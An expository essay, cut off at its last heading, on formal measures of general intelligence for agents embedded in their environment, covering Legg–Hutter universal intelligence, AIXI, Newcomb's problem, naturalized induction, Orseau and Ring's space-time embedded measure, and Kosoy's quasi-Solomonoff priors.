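# Measuring general intelligence in agents that are part of their environment

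## What does the standard measure of general intelligence say, and what does it assume?

An intelligence measure assigns each agent or program a number for how well it achieves goals across possible worlds. It should put a chess computer, a learning algorithm and an animal on one scale without relying on tests built for humans. The best-known candidate is universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007) derived it in *Universal Intelligence* from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

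Legg and Hutter's definition treats the agent and the world as two separate things that exchange messages. But a robot or a person is an embedded agent, meaning that its environment stores it, computes it and can alter it. From 2012 onwards, several theorists proposed measures for embedded agents, built largely from the parts of Legg and Hutter's formula.

### Agent, environment and reward

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends a percept, which consists of an observation *o* and a reward *r*, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent replies with an action *a*. The record of the exchange, o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂ and so on, is the history. A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or its probability, from the history so far. The environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of the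 next percept from the history so far. For the purposes of the measure, the agent is its policy, so the machine's internal workings count only through the actions they produce.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, a guess of one succeeds half the time, and guesses of zero and two each succeed a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins may be biased, a policy that counts the results and adjusts its guess to match will do better over many such games.

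Reducing a stream of rewards to one number requires deciding how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640 and leads from then on. The usual solution is to discount, multiplying a reward *i* cycles ahead by γ^i for some γ below 1. But γ = 0.95 makes an agent look only about 20 cycles ahead, and for any fixed horizon, some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter therefore admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and they define the value V(π, μ) as the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, keep a discount and rescale the result to lie between 0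 and 1. Either version works for the argument here.

Total reward is one example of a utility function, which assigns a value, here between 0 and 1, to a history. Any other bounded function of the history could replace it in the formula. Legg and Hutter grant that a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment would make the framework more accurate, since an agent in full control of its rewards could give itself the maximum forever. For convenience, they treat the goal as part of the environment. This leaves open the ontology problem, which is the difficulty of defining utility over features of the world rather than over the agent's observations.

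### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff distribution

The formal version takes "a wide range of environments" to mean every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. These environments can involve chance. For example, a short program can state that each side of a coin has probability one half, even though it can't predict a long run of tosses. Legg and Hutter exclude incomputable environments partly because many of them have no finite description, so nobody could test an agent in one.

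Infinitely many environments remain, and equal positive weights on all of them would add up to infinity, so some must weigh more than others. Legg and Hutter decide which by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Their example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone continues it with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. On an IQ test, 10 is the correct answer, so test-takers score points for preferring the simpler rule.

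The standard measure defines "simple" exactly, using Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine, print *x*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings have no such shortcut, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. The complexity K(μ) of an environment μ is the complexity of its position in a standard list of all computable environments.

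An environment μ of complexity K(μ) gets weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of program length halves its weight. The result is a form of the Solomonoff distribution, a prior over computable worlds. A second way to construct it is to run the reference machine on a program made of random coin flips. A given program of *l* bits turns up with probability 2^(−l), so the machine produces the output of short programs more often. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give both constructions, which agree up to a constant factor, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

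The distribution has a strong guarantee as a basis for prediction. When a predictor uses it to forecast a computable, deterministic sequence of zeros and ones, the number of mistakes stays below a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity, a result that Leike and Hutter credit to earlier work by Hutter. Whether a definition of intelligence should include Occam's razor is a separate question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and decision-making across many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity as a motive for the formula. The guarantee does not fully answer this objection, because it covers simple worlds and does not show that ours is one.

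### The formula, and why AIXI comes first

Legg and Hutter's measure multiplies weight by value and adds up the products:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), with the sum running over all computable environments μ.

The value V(π, μ) stands for the "ability to achieve goals". The sum over all μ covers the wide range of environments, and the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight than complex ones.

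A toy case with only two environments shows how the parts trade off. Let one have a complexity of 3 bits and the other 5, so that their weights are 1/8 = 0.125 and 1/32 = 0.03125. A fixed policy that happens to suit the 3-bit environment perfectly and fails completely in the 5-bit one earns 1 and 0, and scores 0.125. A learner that loses a little time finding its feet but then does well earns 0.9 in both:

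0.9 × 0.125 + 0.9 × 0.03125 ≈ 0.141.

The learner scores slightly higher. If it had earned 0.8 in each environment, the two would have tied exactly. If the fixed policy had suited the 5-bit environment instead, it would have scored only about 0.031. An agent therefore scores higher by doing well in more environments or in simpler ones.

The full measure sums over infinitely many environments. Nobody can calculate it exactly because no program computes K, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, warn that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Simple environments dominate the sum. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), performance in environments of complexity 100 or less almost completely determines an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. The paper criticises this as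 a bias towards agents that do well in simple environments, though the bias seems hard to avoid given the choice of weights.

Some agents can be compared without calculating their scores. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does extremely well in one fairly complex environment and fails nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and acts randomly a tenth of the time. This learner does poorly in their example of a playground slide, where climbing brings no reward but sliding down in the next cycle brings sixteen times the reward of resting at the bottom in that cycle. It prefers to rest because it considers only the next reward, while a version that looks two steps ahead climbs.

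Extending this series of improvements without limit leads to AIXI, the uncomputable agent that maximises expected reward under the Solomonoff distribution. AIXI's top score follows almost directly from the definitions. If we draw an environment μ at random with probability 2^(−K(μ)) and run the agent in it without revealing the draw, the agent's expected reward is the sum of weight times value over all environments, which is Υ(π). (The weights add up to less than 1, so we assign the remaining probability to a draw that gives no reward.) Leike and Hutter express this as an identity in which a policy's intelligence equals its value in a single "mixture" environment that combines all the others by weight. AIXI is by definition the best policy for that mixture, so no policy can score higher. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the general result as a proposition, that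 a policy has maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence exactly when it is optimal for a Bayesian who holds that prior.

At each step AIXI reweights the environments by how well they predicted the history so far, looks ahead through every possible continuation, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. In the toy case it would begin with odds of four to one in favour of the 3-bit environment. If it then received a percept that had probability 0.1 in the 3-bit environment and 0.8 in the 5-bit one, the odds would become one to two, and AIXI would start to favour actions that suit the 5-bit environment.

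Even this agent does not succeed everywhere. Legg and Hutter describe a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, handing over the note for every "Yes". By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "Yes", but this time the questioner shoots the player. Someone too dim to have noticed the pattern might have said "No" and lived. The measure rewards an agent for making the choice that is best on average over all the worlds compatible with its evidence, and that choice will sometimes be fatal. No policy reaches a score of 0 or 1, because the computable environments counted in every score include one that gives the full reward whatever the agent does and one that never gives any.

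AIXI is guaranteed to rank first only if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) recalls his earlier proof that, with a suitable reference machine, one chosen environment can almost completely determine every agent's score.

### An agent outside the world, with unlimited time to think

The formula treats the policy π and the environment μ as independent objects, which places the agent outside its environment. An environment μ takes actions as inputs and returns percepts, but it contains no description of whatever produced those actions. If μ describes a world in which an anvil falls on the robot, it can at worst return poor rewards from then on. The policy still supplies an action for every later history, because π is a mathematical function that nothing in μ can change. Leike and Hutter allow environments that stop sending percepts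 and note that this can be read as the agent's death, but even then the interaction ends while the policy stays intact.

Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" for this reason, after the doctrine that mind and matter are separate substances. They write that AIXI is usually compared to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating the player. Treating the agent as separate from the world and immune to change by it is called the duality problem, or the anvil problem.

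The separation between agent and environment affects what the agent can learn as well as what can happen to it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) on each environment μ is the same for every agent π, so the existence of this agent rather than another is no evidence about the world. This is plainly false for an agent that evolved or was engineered inside the universe. For example, a world that contains a working chess program is likely to contain programmers.

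The definition also sets no limit on computation. The environment μ must be computable, but the policy π need not be, and π can take any amount of time to choose an action because μ does not change in the meantime. Legg and Hutter left out resource limits deliberately. They argue that if such limits are unavoidable in reality, the definition does not need to include them, and that if some new kind of machine escaped them, it would be odd to deny that the machine was intelligent. They add that a rat with human learning and problem-solving abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They consider efficiency worth pursuing, but separate from intelligence.

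This is reasonable for a definition of ability, and it matters little when the agent is separate from its environment. Leike and Hutter prove that computable policies can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. One such policy stores AIXI's actions for the first *k* steps in a table, with *k* large enough that discounting makes the remaining steps negligible. The table would be enormous, and nobody knows how to fill it in. A more serious problem arises when the agent has to fit inside the world it reasons about. AIXI considers only environments that a program can at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself is not in that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI therefore cannot consider a world that contains a second AIXI, so theorems that assume the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses no longer apply. The same problem arises with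 a single agent if it is part of its own environment.

### Newcomb's problem and the rules of choice

Once the agent's program is part of the world, other things in the world can depend on it. For example, someone may have read the program or run a copy. The standard example in decision theory is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice, and put the million in the closed box only if the prediction was that the agent would take that box alone.

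Legg and Hutter's framework cannot represent this predictor. In an environment μ, percepts may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones, and μ has no access to the policy π. A predictor inside μ could guess from past behaviour, but it could not fill the box according to the policy being evaluated. The problem is hard because the box's contents depend on that policy.

Evidential decision theory values an act by the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probability given that the agent performs the act. In the form that *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) uses, the value of an act A is the sum over outcomes O of P(O | A) · u(A, O). *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) works through the figures for a 99% predictor:

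- Closed box only: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000 dollars.
- Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 dollars.

An evidential agent takes one box, and with these sums it would still do so at any predictor accuracy above 50.05%. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that predictors with good but imperfect accuracy could occur in real life, so the problem may be more than a curiosity.

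Causal decision theory values an act by what it would cause. The agent calculates as if something outside it had set the act, and does not change its beliefs about anything the act cannot influence. The closed box is already full or empty when the agent chooses. If *q* is the agent's probability that the box is full, taking it alone is worth q × 1,000,000 dollars, and taking both boxes is worth q × 1,000,000 + 1,000 dollars. Taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more for any *q*, so a causal agent takes both and, against this predictor, usually leaves with 1,000 dollars.

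Defenders of two-boxing reply that the problem merely rewards irrationality, much as an eccentric could pay people to reason badly. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) answers that the predictor acts only on a forecast of the agent's decision, however the agent reaches it, so the set-up penalises two-boxing itself. This weakens the comparison with the eccentric but does not refute the causal argument that, whatever is in the closed box, taking both boxes yields 1,000 dollars more. That argument is consistent with one-boxers tending to end up richer. The two camps disagree about whether the agent should hold the forecast fixed while it considers acts that the forecast was made to match.

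In updateless decision theory (Wyeth and Hutter cite a 2009 text by Wei Dai), an agent chooses a whole policy or program by its expected results across all possible worlds, without first updating on what it has observed or on which program it turns out to be. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent's program, it will compute the same answer as the agent. The choice of program therefore determines both the prediction and the action, so the updateless agent takes one box.

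## How can the agent be made part of the environment?

Suppose a robot runs an approximation of AIXI, and one of its actions would drop an anvil on its own processor. None of the robot's hypotheses about the environment allows for the anvil destroying the computation that is choosing the action. The robot therefore has no reason to avoid dropping the anvil, unless its past percepts happen to suggest that the rewards afterwards would be poor, and it might even do so to learn what happens.

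Theorists have tried to solve this duality problem in two ways. Some have changed the agent's hypotheses so that they can represent the agent as a physical object. Others have changed the measure so that an agent scores lower if its environment destroys it, whatever the agent believes.

### Naturalized induction

Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, uses two computers, Alice and Everett, to show what is missing from the agent's hypotheses. Alice is the agent and Everett is everything else. Each bit one machine writes on its output tape appears on the other's input tape. Alice starts with four equally likely hypotheses: Everett always writes 0, always writes 1, copies Alice's last bit, or inverts it. If Alice writes 1 and receives 1, only "always 1" and "copies" remain, at 50% each. If the designers built Alice to receive as many 1s as possible, it will now write 1 forever.

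A longer list of hypotheses would let Alice do well against more versions of Everett. But no such list includes the possibility that Everett wipes Alice's working memory or rewrites its program, because the set-up gives Everett no way to do either. In Bensinger's example, a real volcano destroys a robot without sending unhelpful bits to its sensors.

Bensinger calls such reasoners Cartesian and uses "anvil problem" only for the narrower mistake of expecting to outlive one's body. An agent could expect to die and still be unable to consider a pill that alters its memories. A later post in the series, *The Problem with AIXI*, attributes the fault to the Cartesian set-up rather than to AIXI's uncomputability. If that is right, a computable approximation that keeps the set-up will have the same fault.

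The proposed remedy is naturalized induction, which means learning from evidence in a way that treats the learner's own computations as processes in the world. It requires what Bensinger calls bridge hypotheses, which link physical states to the agent's experiences. *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, the post that precedes *Bridge Collapse*, illustrates them with an agent called Cai, which sees patches of cyan, magenta and yellow and supposes that it lives on a small grid of black, white and gray tiles. Two of its hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

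- Hypothesis A has a simple bridge. Black tiles look cyan, white ones yellow and gray ones magenta. The physics is complicated, with exceptions for tiles caught between certain neighbours.
- Hypothesis B has simple physics. Adjacent gray and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else changes. The bridge needs an exception, because a gray tile to the north looks cyan.

The two hypotheses predict different colours later on, so Cai needs a prior that weighs complexity in the physics against complexity in the bridge. If the prior penalizes complicated bridges too little, Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule tying each atom to some experience. If it penalizes them too much, Cai will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own experiences. The designers can't avoid choosing this balance by building in one fixed bridge, because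 they are not certain how the machine's perceptions arise from physics, and the hardware may change.

Bridges can also link experiences to the agent's own hardware. Suppose Cai's goal is to make as many tiles gray as possible, and it comes to believe that its perceptions occur in a particular part of its body. It can then infer that damage to that part would make its later actions worse and leave fewer gray tiles, so it protects the part without any built-in instinct for self-preservation. In the anvil case, Cai can hold the hypothesis that a crushed processor has no experiences.

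This is a sketch of a solution, and Bensinger counts even the formal definition of bridge hypotheses as an open problem. Some readers also doubted the diagnosis. V_V, a commenter on Bensinger's post, argued that the anvil is an ordinary hazard of learning by trial and error in a world where some mistakes are irreversible. An agent that has never met an anvil needs prior knowledge or supervision, and a self-model provides neither. V_V added that people start out as intuitive dualists and still learn that drugs and head injuries affect thinking.

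V_V is right that an agent can't learn what anvils do from a self-model alone. But a self-model lets the agent apply evidence about other machines to itself. If it has seen anvils stop other computers and believes that it is a computer, it can infer that an anvil would stop it too, without having to test this on itself. Bensinger's own reply was that the agent should know everything useful about the physical conditions of its computations, and that death is only one part of this.

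Wei Dai raised a different doubt in the comments on *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, another post in the series. A decision algorithm's output is a logical fact with consequences wherever the algorithm runs, so an updateless agent could reason from those consequences directly, without a special bridge to its experiences. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that this covers at most one aspect of the problem, since it does not explain how to find the processes in a universe that are equivalent to the agent. Both accepted that the problem of how to choose a prior over universes remained unsolved.

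### One distribution for actions and percepts

*Naturalized Induction*, a page summarizing the research problem, lists a formal treatment of the anvil problem as work still to be done. Wyeth and Hutter attempt part of it by making the most direct change to AIXI and proving what goes wrong.

Ordinary AIXI has a prior over environments, which take the agent's actions as given. Wyeth and Hutter's variant, joint AIXI, applies the Solomonoff distribution to the whole record of actions and percepts, as if a single program had produced both. The agent's own actions therefore become evidence about that program. If two hypotheses are equally likely and give the agent's next action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, taking that action moves the odds to nine to one, before any percept arrives. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory.

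Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI's beliefs on perhaps the simplest environment that responds to actions. The agent writes a 0 or a 1, and the environment returns the same bit as a reward. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's distribution gives the resulting percepts a probability that falls towards zero, even though every percept copies the action before it. This does not happen with ordinary AIXI's distribution. The copying environment is one of its hypotheses and always predicts correctly, so the probability of the percepts never drops below that hypothesis's initial weight.

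The failure comes from AIXI's actions, because AIXI itself is outside the class of worlds it can consider. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about which actions it will take, so they assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks them. The adversary causes the failure by picking a sequence of actions that no program can output.

The Solomonoff distribution's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. Rescaling them to add up to 1 removes part of the problem. Wyeth and Hutter show that the predictions then converge on the correct percepts in every deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, even if an adversary picks the actions. Their theorem gives no speed of convergence, and they doubt that it extends to environments that involve chance.

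These results are weaker than the common claim that AIXI breaks down once it is embedded. Joint AIXI may never choose the damaging actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it behaves well in reasonable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds that probably no program can approximate joint AIXI from below. So even in an environment that a program can approximate, the record of joint AIXI's interaction with that environment may lie outside its hypotheses.

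Wyeth and Hutter prefer an approach based on reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about machines that use the same device. This means an agent and the world around it can be equally hard to compute, and the agent's hypotheses then include its own behaviour. They acknowledge that this agent still has unlimited computation, which is a serious limitation. A physical agent has limited computation, and its score should depend on what it can work out with its hardware.

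### From a bounded program to an embedded one

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), reach their measure by removing the agent's privileges in stages. They first limit its computation, using Stuart Russell's 1995 idea of bounded optimality. Russell fixes a machine and looks for the best program it can run, rather than the best conceivable policy. In each cycle the machine runs the program for a set time, such as a hundredth of a second. If no action is ready, the machine outputs a default action and the program continues calculating in the next cycle.

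The value of a program is its average utility over a set of environments, weighted by their probability. Suppose a quick program finds an action worth 0.7 in every cycle. A thorough program finds actions worth 0.9 but needs three cycles for each, and it takes a default action worth 0.1 in the other two. The thorough program averages (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9) / 3 ≈ 0.37, so the quick one is better for this machine. A measure that ignored computing time would rank the thorough program higher.

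*Self-modification.* Orseau and Ring next let the program rewrite itself. They give the agent t̃ computation steps per cycle and l̃ bits of memory, which must hold both its code and its working notes. In cycle *t*, the current program π_t reads only the latest observation and outputs an action a_t together with its own successor, π_(t+1). Anything worth remembering has to go into the successor. Let *h* be the history before cycle *t* and h_t the history including it. The value of the program is then

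V(π_t, h) = Σ π_t(a_t, π_(t+1) | o_(t−1)) · Σ ρ(o_t | h, a_t) · [γ_t · u(h_t) + V(π_(t+1), h_t)].

The first sum runs over every pair of an action and a successor, and the second over every observation. The distribution ρ gives the probability of the environment's next output, *u* is a utility function, and the weights γ_t add up to 1 over all cycles. A program scores well by choosing good actions and good successors within its limits of time and memory, but the environment still can't change the program's code.

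*Space embedding.* Orseau and Ring now store the code and memory in the environment. The program writes only a draft of its successor, π′_t, and the environment determines which program actually exists in the next cycle. Separate channels for actions and observations become unnecessary, because the environment can read what the program writes and can write observations straight into the program's memory. The formula becomes

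V(π_t, h) = Σ π_t(π′_t) · Σ ρ(π_(t+1) | h, π_t, π′_t) · [γ_t · u(h_t) + V(π_(t+1), h_t)],

where the sums run over drafts and over actual successors, and the history now consists of past programs and drafts. An anvil can do real damage here. After it falls, ρ gives high probability to a successor made of scrambled bits. The agent keeps one privilege, since an outside device with unlimited power still executes whatever code the environment has left.

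*Space-time embedding.* In the last stage the environment performs the computation as well. The factor π_t(π′_t), which the outside device used to calculate, becomes another probability about what the environment will do. Both factors now describe the environment's own development, so Orseau and Ring merge them into one step:

V(π_1 … π_(t−1)) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_1 … π_(t−1)) · [γ_t · u(π_1 … π_t) + V(π_1 … π_t)],

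with the sum over all possible π_t. The symbol π_t no longer stands for a rule of choice. It stands for whatever bits the agent's part of the world contains at time *t*. If we expand the recursion, the score of a first program π_1 is the weighted sum of the utilities at all later times that we should expect, given that the agent's part of the world starts out as π_1.

The time limit t̃ disappears, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. Orseau and Ring keep a length limit l̃, but only for the first program, π_1, since the best π_1 might otherwise be infinitely long. They interpret l̃ as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. Later programs may be any size. The limit also leaves only finitely many candidates for π_1, so at least one must have the highest score.

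### An agent with a heart

Orseau and Ring illustrate the measure with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to their neighbours' states. The first program π_1 is a square block of l̃ cells, and the cells around it may start in any state. Some critical part of the block forms a pattern they call the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 as long as the heart keeps its pattern and 0 once it is gone. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best π_1 is the block whose heart is expected to survive longest.

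Suppose one block leaves its heart exposed, so that it survives each step with probability 0.9. Another block builds a shield during the first step, which lowers the heart's chance of surviving that step to 0.8 but makes it safe afterwards. If the score is the heart's average chance of having survived over three steps, the exposed block scores (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) / 3 ≈ 0.81 and the shielded one 0.80. Over four steps, the exposed block's score drops to about 0.77, while the shielded one's stays at 0.80. A longer horizon therefore favours blocks that protect themselves. With enough cells, a block might also detect gliders and respond.

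In this example the glider corresponds to the anvil, and the measure counts the damage directly. The block need not represent the utility function or believe that it has a heart. Orseau and Ring also do not require an agent to solve the problems of reasoning about itself. They calculate how each candidate would fare and choose the best, which will reason about itself as much as that helps it score well in its environment. So the measure deals with duality when we score an agent, but it gives little guidance on how to design a good one. The designer still faces the problems that *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys, such as how an agent can rely on a model of the world that must fit inside that world.

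The boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid may disappear soon after the first step. Orseau and Ring suggest treating π_t from then on as a window containing the cells that the utility function evaluates. The window can follow a heart that moves away from its original cells. It can also cover the whole grid, so that the goal might be to keep as many cells as possible switched on.

### Why no agent is best everywhere

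An environment that contains the agent's code can respond to the code as well as to the agent's behaviour. Orseau and Ring use this to show that no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent π, they describe an environment that checks the stored program and gives reward 0 forever if it finds π and reward 1 forever otherwise. Every other agent beats π in that environment, and a similar environment exists for each of them.

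Behaving well does not help π, because its reward depends on its code. If we add one idle line to that code, the new program takes the same actions but receives full reward. This could not happen in Legg and Hutter's framework, where two agents that always act alike must receive the same rewards. An environment that can read code can also include Newcomb's predictor, which inspects the program before it fills the box.

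The result rules out an agent that does best in every environment, but not one that has the highest average under a particular ρ. Environments designed to defeat a single program may have little weight in that average. Their weight depends on ρ, so a ranking of embedded agents is meaningful only once ρ is specified.

### Does the fault lie with an interpreter?

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues instead that the damaging separation is between software and hardware. He writes f₁ for the software, f₂ for the interpreter that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ for the reality in which it pursues its goals. Performance is f₃(f₂(f₁)), which depends on the software and interpreter together, so any claim about how intelligent the software is on its own would be subjective. Bennett calls making such claims computational dualism.

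The argument works for programs, because a string of bits that steers a robot on one processor may do nothing on another, so nobody can score the string without knowing which processor will run it. The argument fits Legg and Hutter's measure less well, because they score a policy, a mathematical function that needs no interpreter. Bennett appeals to Leike and Hutter's finding that AIXI is guaranteed to rank first only if it shares the measure's reference machine. But that machine sets the weights of the environments and does not run the agent's code, so the finding shows that the score depends on the prior, not that it depends on the hardware. Bennett also describes his three-function notation as very informal.

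Orseau and Ring's last stage already addresses the valid part of his complaint. Whatever executes π_1 is part of the environment, so ρ also describes the interpreter. The same bits will still score differently under a ρ with different hardware, as they should for a physical machine.

Bennett's own proposal starts from states of the environment and treats a statement as the set of states in which it is true. A finite vocabulary of such statements, such as all those about one computer, forms an "abstraction layer". Within this layer, a task pairs inputs with correct outputs. The learner should choose the "weakest" policy that fits the known examples, meaning the one compatible with the most further statements. According to Bennett, this policy is the most likely to generalise, and in his earlier experiments weak policies generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of simple ones.

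The proof assumes that all tasks in the vocabulary are equally likely. Bennett defends this by saying that any other distribution would build a preference for some goals into the environment. But a different vocabulary yields a different set of tasks, and equal probabilities over that set need not match those over the first. So the result still depends on an outside choice, now of vocabulary rather than interpreter. Bennett's upper bound on intelligence avoids this by using the best possible vocabulary, but he concedes that reaching it would require searching through infinitely many vocabularies.

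### A distribution that nobody has specified

In Orseau and Ring's formula, everything the agent does and everything that happens to it comes from the distribution ρ. Vanessa Kosoy, who proposed her own measures under the name Squark, objected in 2013 that the framework is too general if nothing constrains ρ. Wyeth and Hutter share this concern. They grant that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that it is useful as a theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions.

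An extreme case supports the objection. Let ρ be a distribution under which the heart survives forever if the agent's block starts out blank apart from the heart, and disappears at once otherwise. The formula allows this ρ, and under it the most intelligent program is an almost empty block.

In a footnote, Orseau and Ring suggest treating ρ as a universal distribution, because nobody knows the true environment for certain, but biasing it with all the relevant knowledge we have. They would also accept a single accurate model of the real world, although they consider this less realistic. They admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", meaning the universe we live in. Their example of useful knowledge is that our universe lets intelligent patterns persist for long periods, partly because skulls protect them.

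The score depends heavily on the bias in ρ. Suppose we used the plain Solomonoff distribution for ρ and took π_1 as the first state of the agent's part of the world. Many simple continuations would repeat those bits forever or replace them with zeros. To continue the sequence by running π_1 as code, a world-program must also describe a computer, which makes it longer and so gives it less weight. Much of the score would then come from worlds in which π_1 never runs, and a carefully written program might gain little over a random string of the same length. For the score to reflect the quality of the program, ρ has to contain some information about the machine that runs it, but Orseau and Ring give no rule for adding it.

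## What prior suits a universe that contains the agent?

Kosoy's answer is to build a guess about the machine into the prior. Anyone who writes code for a robot has to assume something about how its processor works. The plain Solomonoff distribution makes no such assumption, so Kosoy judged it too general for a world that contains the agent. (Kosoy, a mathematics graduate, had worked in software since 2004, mostly on computer vision.)

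The innate model is the set of assumptions about the universe and the agent's hardware that the programmer builds into the measure. Kosoy wrote it as D in 2013 and as N in 2014. The agent must be able to doubt it, since an agent certain of a full model would have nothing to learn and could never correct a mistake in it. The quasi-Solomonoff distribution therefore gives more probability to worlds that obey the innate model for some time, and what happens afterwards follows the Solomonoff distribution.

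### Three kinds of innate model

The 2013 version describes the universe as a sequence of states υ₁, υ₂, υ₃, …, each encoded as a natural number. A state might record the contents of a computer and its input and output registers, or the cells of a grid like the Game of Life. A parameter *t*, the learning time, sets how long the innate model holds. Surviving copies of the 2013 post lack several formula images, so the formulas below are reconstructed from its definitions in words. S is the Solomonoff distribution.

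- A constraint model says only which changes of state are possible. It might require a computer's memory to follow the rules of its processor while letting the input register change in any way. The prior is S(υ₁υ₂… | D permits every change up to step t).
- A complete model gives a probability for each state, given all the earlier ones. The next state has probability D(υ_k | υ₁…υ_(k−1)) up to step *t*, and S(υ_k | υ₁…υ_(k−1)) after that.
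- A dynamics model gives the probability of each state from the previous *n* states, by a rule that is the same at all times. It does not cover how the universe began. To combine it with S, draw one universe from S, let D generate a second from the first one's opening *n* states, and keep only the cases where the two agree up to step *t*. The first *t* states then have probability proportional to S(υ₁…υ_t) · D(υ_(n+1)…υ_t | υ₁…υ_n), and S governs the rest.

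Suppose a constraint model requires one bit in the machine's clock to flip at each of the first t steps, and only three programs could describe the world. A 2-bit program keeps the bit at 0 forever. A 3-bit program flips it forever. A 10-bit program flips it for 100 steps and then freezes it, perhaps because an anvil has landed on the machine. Their Solomonoff weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1024, so with t = 0 the world whose clock never runs is the most probable. With t = 10 that world is ruled out, and the clock that runs forever is 128 times as probable as the one that freezes. With t = 1,000 only the clock that runs forever is left.

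Kosoy interprets *t* as the amount of evidence for the innate model, as if the programmer had watched the machine follow the model for *t* steps. After that, the machine can break. The 2013 measures take the agent's program from the state at step *t*, which is when the model's guarantee ends. The machine will probably keep working, but only because simple worlds that have followed the rules for a long time tend to keep following them.

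### A gradual cut-off

*Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014), in which Kosoy applies updateless decision theory, replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. A hypothesis H is a program that computes each state of the universe from the earlier ones. Its weight is

QS(H) = 2^(−L(H)) · (1 − e^(−t(H)/t)),

where L(H) is its length in bits and t(H) is the time for which it remains compatible with the innate model. The parameter *t* is now the timescale over which the programmer expects the model to hold. Dividing each weight by the total turns them into probabilities. The formula covers deterministic models and constraint models, and Kosoy says that it can be generalised to models with chance.

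The second factor is close to 1 if H agrees with the model for much longer than *t*, and close to t(H)/t if it agrees for a much shorter time. It equals the probability that an exponentially distributed waiting time with mean *t* ends before H departs from the model. So we get the 2014 weight by applying the 2013 cut-off at this random time and averaging.

For example, hypothesis H1 might be 10 bits long and agree with the innate model for 1 step, while H2 might be 16 bits long and agree for 1,000 steps.

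| t | Weight of H1 | Weight of H2 | H1's share of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 86% |
| 64 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 50% |
| 100 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 39% |
| 10,000 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6% |

H1 is six bits shorter, which multiplies its relative weight by 64. Agreeing for only one step divides that weight by about *t*, so the two weights cross near t = 64.

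### Can a short false hypothesis dominate?

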